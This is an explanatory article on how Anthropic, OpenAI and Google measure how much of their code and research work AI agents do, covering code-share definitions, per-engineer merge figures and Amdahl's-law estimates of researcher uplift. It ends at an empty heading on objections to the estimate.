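# How AI companies compare their internal AI agents with their own research staff

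## What AI companies report about their agents and their staff

The largest AI developers use their own models for part of the engineering and research behind their next models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, publish the most figures on how large that part is. Google publishes fewer. The figures include counts of code, scores on tests built from work that employees once did, and employees' own estimates of how much more they get done with the models.

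People outside the companies follow these numbers because AI that speeds up its own development could change how fast the whole field moves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that this might bring both benefits and dangerous capabilities sooner, and might leave fewer people in a position to check the work. They also found large gaps in the evidence on how far automation has gone. Anthropic said it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 because the public lacks a view into AI companies. Developers also use such figures to judge whether a model has reached a safety threshold, a level of capability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

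### Agents, pull requests and the research job

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using tools, with little human input. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study of Codex written largely by OpenAI staff, contrasts chatbots, which answer questions, with agents, which take over a job and do it by opening files, running commands and creating or changing documents and programs. For example, an agent told that an export button has stopped working can search the code for the fault, edit the files, run the tests, try again if they fail and return a finished change.

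Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of Claude, gives a rough chronology. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chat window. Agents that could write and edit entire files followed in 2025 and 2026. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Staff often have a model before customers do, so a published figure may describe an internal model that outsiders cannot yet try.

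Software companies keep their programs in a shared codebase. To change it, an engineer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared version. Colleagues review the change and automatic tests run on it, and if it passes, someone merges it. Anthropic has automated part of the review by having Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Much of the code researchers write is never merged because it is a one-off script or a trial version of an experiment, so a count of merged code leaves out work that a count of all code includes.

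Anthropic divides model building into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). A research engineer does some of both. Chan and colleagues break the work into stages. For example, suppose a team suspects that a model would learn arithmetic better if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones.

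Somebody has to decide that this idea is worth testing before the others on the list. Somebody then designs the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. While the experiment runs, perhaps across many machines, a person or a program has to watch it for signs of failure. Large training runs are harder to manage because they can need judgement and repairs partway through. Once the results are in, the team has to work out whether the easy-first model was really better or just had luckier settings, and what to test next.

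*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks, but the tasks in its closest entry to an AI researcher are broad, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI's category for running things covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping the service that customers use reliable. Few published figures are nearly that detailed. Most are about writing code, and Chan and colleagues point out that the standard public tests also concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out choosing research ideas.

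### Who publishes what, and where

The oldest regular outlet for these comparisons is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* has a section on self-improvement that includes questions from the company's interviews for research engineers and a test in which models try to reproduce pull requests by OpenAI employees. OpenAI said a key goal of this work was to measure whether models can automate the research engineer's job. Anthropic has reported staff surveys in its system cards.

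Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which present arguments about the risks its models pose and draw on material that outsiders mostly cannot see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February 2026 report and found that it relied on internal suites of research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. METR later had much wider access, which it used for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

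The figures that reach the press usually come from essays and company posts. *When AI builds itself* contains several of them, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, made the same case in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Anthropic's September measurements cover how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Campbell (2026) put the share of work that Claude "leads" in a headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

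OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), eleven days earlier. The company reported that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and announced that it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system to which a person can delegate clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher several days.

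OpenAI is also the main source of usage figures. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same post. Johnston and colleagues found that in June the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. OpenAI also says that 98% of its employees use Codex agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, noted that all the metrics come from OpenAI itself. Such figures show how much staff rely on agents but don't measure what the staff achieve.

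Google's best-known figure is that about half of its new code is AI-generated, which Chan and colleagues take from its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's executives give such numbers to investors on earnings calls, usually in a sentence and without explaining the method. Meta, xAI and the large Chinese developers appear to have published no series comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though they may still hold unpublished data. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI for a joint study of risks.

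| Kind of figure | What it reports | Main publishers | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | The fraction of a stated body of code that AI wrote | Anthropic, Google | Essays, interviews, earnings calls |
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per person, against an earlier period | Anthropic | Essays |
| Pull request tests | How often an agent can redo a change that an employee made | OpenAI | System cards |
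| Contests | Results of models and researchers on one task | Anthropic | Essays |
| Staff surveys | Employees' estimates of their output with and without AI | Anthropic | System cards, essays |
| Ratings of AI-led work | The share of research and development that AI leads | Anthropic | Company posts |
| Usage | Staff using agents, spending, volume of text | OpenAI | Company posts, papers |

### Four questions to ask of any figure

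Readers can avoid much of the confusion over these numbers by knowing what unit of work each one uses, which people the AI is compared with, who judges the result, and what would have happened without AI.

The unit of comparison may be a line of code, a pull request, a session with an agent, an experiment or a whole project, and these differ greatly in size. OpenAI noted that its own interview questions take about an hour, whereas real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. A high score on hour-long problems therefore does not show whether a model can manage the longer ones.

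The human in these comparisons is often loosely defined. It may be the average employee of some earlier year, the colleague who wrote the original pull request, or a skilled researcher with a fixed number of hours. In a survey, it is the respondent, imagining the same job without AI. Researchers use the term "human baseline" for the measured performance of people on the same task. The share of code credited to AI has no human baseline, because it only divides the credit for finished code between people and machines.

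The judge is sometimes software and sometimes a person. In OpenAI's pull request test, hidden automatic tests determine whether the agent's change works. Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge whether a coding session succeeded. Survey respondents judge themselves. An automatic test can establish that code runs correctly, but Anthropic's definition of good code also requires that another engineer can understand it and build on it, which usually takes a reader to judge.

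What would have happened without AI is the hardest of the four to determine, because nobody observes it directly. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people may use AI. Without a trial, somebody has to guess whether an employee would have done the same work by hand later or never started it. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so the estimate measures the size of the job rather than time saved.

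Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, repeats the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on because AI has made them easier. His examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and reworking a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI can greatly speed up such a task, but useful output increases by less.

### Speedup, output and acceleration

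Companies and commentators use "productivity" and "uplift" for several quantities that can differ by a factor of five or more in the same office. The three that matter most are task speedup, output multiple and research acceleration. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they differ.

Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A researcher who used to need eight hours to code an idea, and needs one hour with an agent, has a task speedup of 8.

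Besides coding, each experiment also takes her six hours to choose it, check the run and read the results, and the agent does not shorten that work. An experiment that used to take her 14 hours now takes seven, so she completes six in a 42-hour week instead of three. Her output multiple, which is what she produces with AI divided by what she would produce without it, is 2. Even an agent that coded instantly would raise it only to 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports reaching this limit when growing volumes of code made human review the new bottleneck.

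Over the same period, the company's models improve 1.3 times as fast as they did the year before, so the research acceleration is 1.3. It is lower than 2 because training runs take as long as before and the extra experiments have to share the same computers. The research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and they expected the same constraint to limit progress in reality, even if AI supplied abundant research labour.

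A rough formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety group, models the pace of research as

(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If the researcher's doubled output is typical and equivalent to staff working twice as fast, and computing power stays fixed, research goes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. The essay attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is then (2/3 × 1.46) + 1/3 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, close to the invented 1.3. The exponents are one forecaster's guesses. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.15 and 1.42 times as fast, respectively.

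The essay also shows that "four times as productive" can mean different things. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having everybody do all their work, including meetings, at four times the speed, or as much as having four times as many employees of the same quality. Redwood Research rates multiplying the number of employees as much less valuable than multiplying their speed by the same amount, because work that has to happen in sequence can't be divided among more people.

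Research acceleration also has a different point of comparison from the other two quantities. Task speedup and output multiple compare work done with AI to the same work done without it, while research acceleration compares a company to its own past, and much else may have changed in the meantime. Computing power is the most obvious possibility. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that ideas and the machines to test them on are each of little use without the other. If the invented company had also doubled its computing power for experiments, the same formula would put its acceleration at about 1.67 instead of 1.31, without any improvement in its agents.

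## The share of a company's code written by AI

A company calculating the share of its code written by AI has to decide which code to credit to AI and which total to divide it by. Companies rarely publish either choice, but Google's engineers have published both for one version of the figure. In their data, the share ranged from under a third to over two thirds depending only on how they treated pasted text.

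### How the fraction is worked out

The oldest method counts characters in a code editor. Many editors suggest the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept them. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, divided the number of characters engineers accepted from such suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed by hand. The result was 50%, excluding pasted text.

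That omission matters because programmers paste a lot of code. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2025), who built a tool at Google for tidying up pasted code, found that engineers there paste code four times as often as they type it. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) calculated AI's share with and without pastes for the same four weeks of March 2025. AI had written 28.7% of the code when the total included pastes, apart from very long ones and whole files, and 70.6% when it included no pastes. These figures imply that of every 100 characters, AI supplied about 29, while engineers typed about 12 and pasted the other 59.

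It is defensible either to count pasted code or to leave it out. An engineer who moves an old block of code from one file to another has written nothing new, which is a reason to leave pastes out. But engineers also paste code from chatbots, so including pastes counts some AI-written code against AI's share. The share also depends on how convenient the tool is. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that better caching, which let the editor reuse suggestions it had already fetched, raised AI's share by 41% in relative terms.

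Counting code written by agents requires another method, because agents write whole files without anyone typing in an editor. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, shows when an agent opens a pull request from its own account. An agent that works through a person's account may instead add a tag naming itself as co-author. If the tag is missing, the code is counted as human-written. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* (2026), a page that tracks the agent's public work, counted 5.1 million pull requests as of June 2026. Amplifying treats such counts as minimums and warns that those based on tags can vary by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next.

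AI's share also depends on whether it is measured in pull requests or lines of code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That figure can't be converted into a share of lines. If an agent opens one pull request of 5,000 lines and people open nine pull requests of ten lines each, AI's share is 10% by pull request and 98% by line.

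Code that engineers edit after AI writes it is the hardest to credit. Google's formula credits AI with every character an engineer accepts and doesn't subtract any that she later deletes. In the March 2025 data, an accepted suggestion added 62 characters on average. If she retypes half of a suggestion that long, the formula counts 62 characters for AI and 31 for her, an AI share of 67%, although AI wrote only half of the code that remains. Counting lines can also misattribute edited code. Git, the program most teams use to track changes, shows who last changed each line, so an engineer who corrects one word can get credit for a whole line that AI wrote. Anthropic reports its figure in lines but doesn't explain how it credits lines that both Claude and a person worked on.

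The share also depends on which code is counted. Suppose that in one week a company merges 10,000 lines into production, the code that runs its products and systems. AI wrote half of those lines, and ordinary non-AI programs generated another 2,000, such as configuration files. The company's staff also produce 40,000 lines of scripts that they run once or twice and throw away, and AI wrote 38,000 of those.

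| Code included | Lines by AI | All lines | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production merges | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Production merges, without the program-generated lines | 5,000 | 8,000 | 62.5% |
| Scripts | 38,000 | 40,000 | 95% |
| Everything | 43,000 | 50,000 | 86% |

A spokesperson could truthfully give any of these figures as the share of code written by AI. If staff asked for twice as many scripts the next week, in the same proportions, the AI-written share of all code would reach 90% with no change in the production code.

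### Google: from a quarter to three quarters

On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that more than a quarter of all new code at Google was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (Pichai, 2024). This was the first figure in the company's best-known series. Four months earlier, Google's engineers had published a figure of 50%. The share is unlikely to have halved while the tools were improving, and a different treatment of pasted text would explain the gap. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts Pichai's figure for April 2025 at around 30%, close to the 28.7% that Google's engineers had measured the month before, counting pasted text in the total. Google has not confirmed that the two numbers were calculated the same way.

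By autumn 2025 Google's figure was 50%, which is the "about half" that Chan and colleagues cite. On 22 April 2026, Pichai announced in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75% of all new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". This rise looks very steep, because the company's finance chief was still giving about 50% on 4 February, eleven weeks earlier, according to Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New* (2026). She may have been repeating an old number, or engineers may have changed their habits that fast.

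Google may also have changed its method. Pichai said that Google was moving to agents, and a count of characters accepted in an editor would miss most of what agents write, so Google presumably had to extend the count. He gave no formula for either the 50% or the 75%. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* notes that some employees at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, may use Anthropic's Claude Code, so the figure does not measure Google's own models alone.

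Google does not seem to have updated the number since April. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year job in three months, but he did not give a percentage for AI-written code. In late October, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure.

### Anthropic and the 90% prediction

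In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not limit the prediction to Anthropic, but it was bold even there. The company has since disclosed that Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits, in percentage terms, before February 2025, when it released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

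Six months later Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The following month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles reported the "absolutely true" claim but mostly left out this qualification.

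In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, examined the claim by going through the exact wording of each statement and drawing on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He read the prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic only. He took it to cover the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's codebases. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably scripts that nobody merges.

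Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed on that reading. A minority of teams merged code that was about 90% AI-written, but the average across the company was more like 50%. If he counted all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He thought this broader share was hard to measure and was not what most people would take Amodei to mean. He also wrote that an Anthropic employee who had given the 90% figure at a conference was simply wrong.

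Outsiders cannot check the 50% figure because it rests partly on private conversations, but Anthropic's later figures support his account of the ambiguity. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, with no denominator. Anthropic later stated in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to a footnote, the figure of 90% or more that its leaders had quoted publicly was an estimate that included scripts and experimental code.

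Because of the same footnote, the 80% is the best-documented figure that any of the three companies has given for its code as a whole. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because the rest includes program-generated code, which people didn't write by hand either. Greenblatt had asked for roughly this, a specific number with an explanation of what it included, though he wanted it in a more formal document such as a system card.

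He had also guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. May 2026 was the fourteenth month. We can't tell from "more than 80%" whether merged code had reached 90% by then. Amodei was clearly wrong about the six months, but he was much closer to right about the direction than most people would have expected from a share of a few per cent.

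### OpenAI, and engineers who write no code

OpenAI's statements are less precise. At its developer conference in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", according to techyes' *Sam Altman* (2025). Altman was describing the people who write the code, so his statement would cover all the code of an engineer who uses Codex once a week and types everything else by hand.

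OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to giving a code share in spring 2026, when he put AI's part in the company's coding at roughly 80%. He added that it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) gives two readings of this figure: AI wrote 80% of the lines that staff committed, or AI had some part in 80% of the coding work, even if it only completed a line. The Next Web thinks his added remark fits the second reading better. OpenAI appears not to have published a measured share since, although it publishes plenty of usage data.

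In a podcast a few weeks earlier, Brockman had used 80% for a different measure, saying that in December 2025 models had gone from being able to do about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. Drecksler's newsletter item, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%*, reported this as the share of code that the tools write. The two can differ because engineers may still do tasks that a model could do. Microsoft's figure also changed in retelling. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Other accounts have him saying about 30% of the company's code.

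Individual engineers often go further and claim that AI writes 100% of their code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months. He said he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as "roon" said much the same, as did a researcher speaking at an OpenAI forum about the company's study of Codex use.

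These claims may well be true. If so, an expert who knows the tools can do a full-time engineering job without typing code, which was not possible a few years ago. But the claims don't indicate a company's average, because the people who make them tend to be the most enthusiastic users, and Cherny heads the product. Cherny also wrote that the share across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", while the company's spokesperson, asked about the same period, said 70% to 90%.

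### Why a high share can go with a small speedup

Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader objected in the comments that code has to pass review before anyone merges it, so a gain that small would mean quality had fallen badly. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

The objection has some force, but Amdahl's law applies here too, because typing code may be only a small part of an engineer's day. An engineer might spend two hours of an eight-hour day typing code. If she hands all of it to an agent but needs one hour to describe what she wants and check the result, the same work takes her seven hours. AI then writes 100% of her code, but her output multiple is only 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14.

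The extra code may also go into the "Cadillac tasks" that Kwa describes. If another engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand while an agent adds 9,000 lines of dashboards and small tools, AI's share of his code is 90%, even if he had little need for the additions. Code has become easy to produce. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on pace for 14 billion that year. The world's useful software is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast.

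Code review also offsets part of the gain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Autocomplete-style assistants and agents both raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

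Google has measured output directly for one of its tools, which edits selected code on request. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who adopted it in 2024 with 18,000 who did not, adjusting for role, experience and earlier output. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month, with the largest effect in the first two months. Adoption was not random, however, and the tool was far weaker than a 2026 agent. The reported increase at OpenAI with agents is larger, though still modest compared with the adoption rate. According to LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026), 95% of OpenAI's engineers used Codex every week and pull requests rose by 70%.

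Speedups can be much larger on single projects. Pichai reported that agents and engineers had finished one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. A migration rewrites a large amount of existing code in a new form, which suits agents unusually well and adds many lines to AI's total. The sixfold speedup is therefore probably not typical of everyday work at Google.

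The share of code written by AI can also understate what AI contributes. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company says this would normally have taken two to three days. The fix for such a fault may be a single line, which adds almost nothing to AI's share of the code despite the time saved.

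The figure does reflect adoption and a certain kind of trust. Customers and colleagues depend on production code, and somebody has to answer for it. Drecksler notes that OpenAI, for example, makes sure a person is responsible for all the code it merges. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% within about fifteen months, which means that its engineers changed how they work and kept accepting the results.

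They can have that trust and still think the code is worse than their own. Many Anthropic staff believed in late 2025 that Claude's code was still worse than human code, though it already made up a large part of what they merged. Management also drives some of the adoption. Jacobs reports that Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and that Meta has set targets for it. One target was for 65% of the engineers on certain teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.

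### Which figures can be compared

| Company and date | Code share | Unit | Body of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters | Typed or autocompleted, without pastes |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | Not stated | "All new code" |
| Google, March 2025 | 28.7% | Characters | Typed, autocompleted and most pasted code |
| Google, March 2025 | 70.6% | Characters | Typed or autocompleted, without pastes |
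| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | Not stated | "All new code" |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | Not stated | "All new code" |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines | Merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders, by May 2026 | 90% or more | Estimate | Includes scripts and experiments |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | About 80% | Not stated | Not stated |
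| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Not stated | Some projects |
| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | Not stated | New code |

Anthropic's two figures for merged code, low single digits in early 2025 and 80% in May 2026, are the safest to compare because they come from one source and measure the same thing. Greenblatt's figure of 50% for autumn 2025 also covers merged lines and falls between them, but it is an outsider's estimate. Google's engineers used the same formula for 50% in June 2024 and 70.6% in March 2025, so those two figures are also comparable. Pichai's figures are probably comparable with each other up to spring 2025. The change from autocomplete to agents makes later comparisons doubtful, and the jump from 50% to 75% could partly reflect a change in what Google counts.

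Comparisons between companies are much weaker. Google's figure is 75% and OpenAI's and Anthropic's are both 80%, but only Anthropic has said what its figure includes. If Google had left pasted code out of the denominator, it could have announced 71% in spring 2025, when its chief executive was saying about 30%. Figures for the wider industry are even less comparable. EconoTimes reports a 42% average for 2025 from the software company Sonar, but this is based on respondents' guesses about their own code and includes code that AI only "significantly assisted".

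The share also cannot exceed 100%, so Anthropic's can rise by at most about another 20 points, however much better its models become. Some of the remaining lines come from ordinary programs and may never count as Claude's. The amount of code each engineer merges has no such limit, and at Anthropic it has risen eightfold.

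## Code merged per engineer and what it says about research speed

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Unlike the share of code written by AI, this figure compares engineers who have agents with engineers at the same company who didn't, so it comes closer to measuring how much more engineers produce with agents. But it still counts lines of code, and estimating research speed from that count requires several assumptions that outsiders mostly can't check.

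### How Anthropic arrives at eight

Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, with the first coding agents, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimates that it was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second. Almost four fifths of the increase came within six months.

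Anthropic's essay gives two baselines. The main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while the introduction compares today with 2021 to 2025. They can't both be exactly right, because 2025 was already higher than the years before it, but the difference is fairly small. Even if engineers had merged code at 2.5 times the earlier rate throughout 2025, the five-year average would be 1.3 times that rate, and the multiple would be about 6 instead of 8. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024 as the baseline.

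The word "typical" is a bigger problem, because Kwa reads the figure as total code divided by the number of contributors, which is a mean. Anthropic has not published a median. If nine engineers in a team of ten merge as much code as before and the tenth uses many agents to merge 71 times as much, the team's mean is eight times what it was.

The footnotes explain little about the method, and the one attached to the eightfold figure is about the strain on GitHub. Kwa notes that the chart counts anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor. A salesperson who merged one small fix would count as much as a full-time engineer and pull the average down. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise, although Kwa doubts that this has happened on a large scale.

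Claude's share of the code gives a rough check on where those lines came from. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers now type very little, so they probably didn't write all of that by hand. Some of it must be program-generated code or Claude's work that the attribution system missed, or else Claude's true share is well above 80%.

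Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It still takes the rise as a sign of acceleration, and says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. It also says the rise fits its employees' own estimates, which had a median of about four times the output.

### The ceiling when only coding gets faster

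Suppose coding takes up a fraction p of a researcher's working time, and an agent makes coding s times as fast. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) of a day for everything else plus p/s for the coding. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law written as a formula.

| Coding's share of time (p) | Overall speedup if coding is 8 times as fast | Overall speedup if coding is instant |
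|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 5 |

If a researcher spends half her time coding, an agent that speeds up her coding eightfold makes her work 1.78 times as fast overall, and an infinitely fast agent would only double her speed. The share of the week she spent coding before agents matters far more than coding speedups beyond eightfold. Anthropic does not give that share. Kwa assumes it is half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

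Anthropic's eightfold figure is the increase in how much code people merge in a day. It equals s, which is how much faster an hour of coding goes, only if people spend as many hours on coding as they did before.

Suppose a researcher who spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on other work starts using an agent with s = 8. If each project still needs the same amount of code and other work, she finishes 1.78 times as many projects and merges 1.78 times as much code, while spending less than five hours a week on coding. To merge eight times as much code, she would have to keep coding for 20 hours a week and put far more code into each project.

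If code and other work always come in fixed proportions, code output can't rise faster than the number of projects completed. If half the work is outside coding, code output can at most double, however fast the agent is. For it to rise eightfold, coding must have taken at least seven eighths of the working week in 2024, which nobody seems to believe about a research company.

Since Anthropic saw an eightfold rise, the proportions must have changed, unless AI has sped up the other work enormously too. Some of the new code may replace other effort. For example, a researcher might have an agent build five versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which one to build. Some may be code that no project needed. In both cases, an extra line adds less to research than a line did in 2024.

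### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out how much less, and what is left over for research. He used a production function, which is the economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, is here

research output = (code)^p × (other work)^(1 − p).

Kwa assumed that AI gives no help with the other work, so the amount of that work stays constant. With p = 0.5 and eight times the code, research output is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times what it was. Kwa calls this output multiple researcher uplift. It means that AI is worth as much as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything.

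The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. Kwa therefore switched to a more general formula in which this can vary, using a parameter called the elasticity of substitution (σ). The higher σ is, the more easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, the two inputs must come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, it reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

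He also assumed that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. For each σ, the eightfold rise then fixes how much AI must have sped up coding, how much time people now spend on it, and the uplift. With p = 0.5, his equations give these results:

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Value of one more line (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
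| 0 | None is enough | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 0.60 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster shift their time to the other work, so only an enormous coding speedup could explain eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The size of the speedup and the share of time spent coding nearly offset each other, so the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any elasticity of substitution (σ) from 0.5 to 2. Kwa rejects values of σ as low as 0.3 because they imply that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, which he finds implausible.

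The last column follows from his assumption about time. If people divide their hours well, an hour of coding is worth as much as an hour of anything else, so the value of a line is the uplift divided by the coding speedup. The closer the work is to needing coding and other tasks in fixed proportions, the closer the value of the extra code gets to zero.

This stability depends on holding p at 0.5. With p = 0.25 the Cobb-Douglas version gives an uplift of 1.68, and with p = 0.8 it gives 5.28. Kwa says he is quite unsure about p and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

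Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. For example, an agent might make a throwaway dashboard 27 times as fast to write, but the core training code only three times as fast. Much of the eightfold rise would then come from dashboards, and the uplift would be smaller. After allowing for this and other problems, his central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5, and he thought it was "probably over 2".

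That estimate is for people, and research also needs computers. Kwa uses the labour exponent of 0.55 from Redwood Research's formula to convert an uplift of 2.83 into research that goes 1.77 times as fast with fixed computing power. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as assumed in the same essay, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. By Kwa's conversion, a doubling would require an uplift of about 3.5.

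### Objections to the estimate

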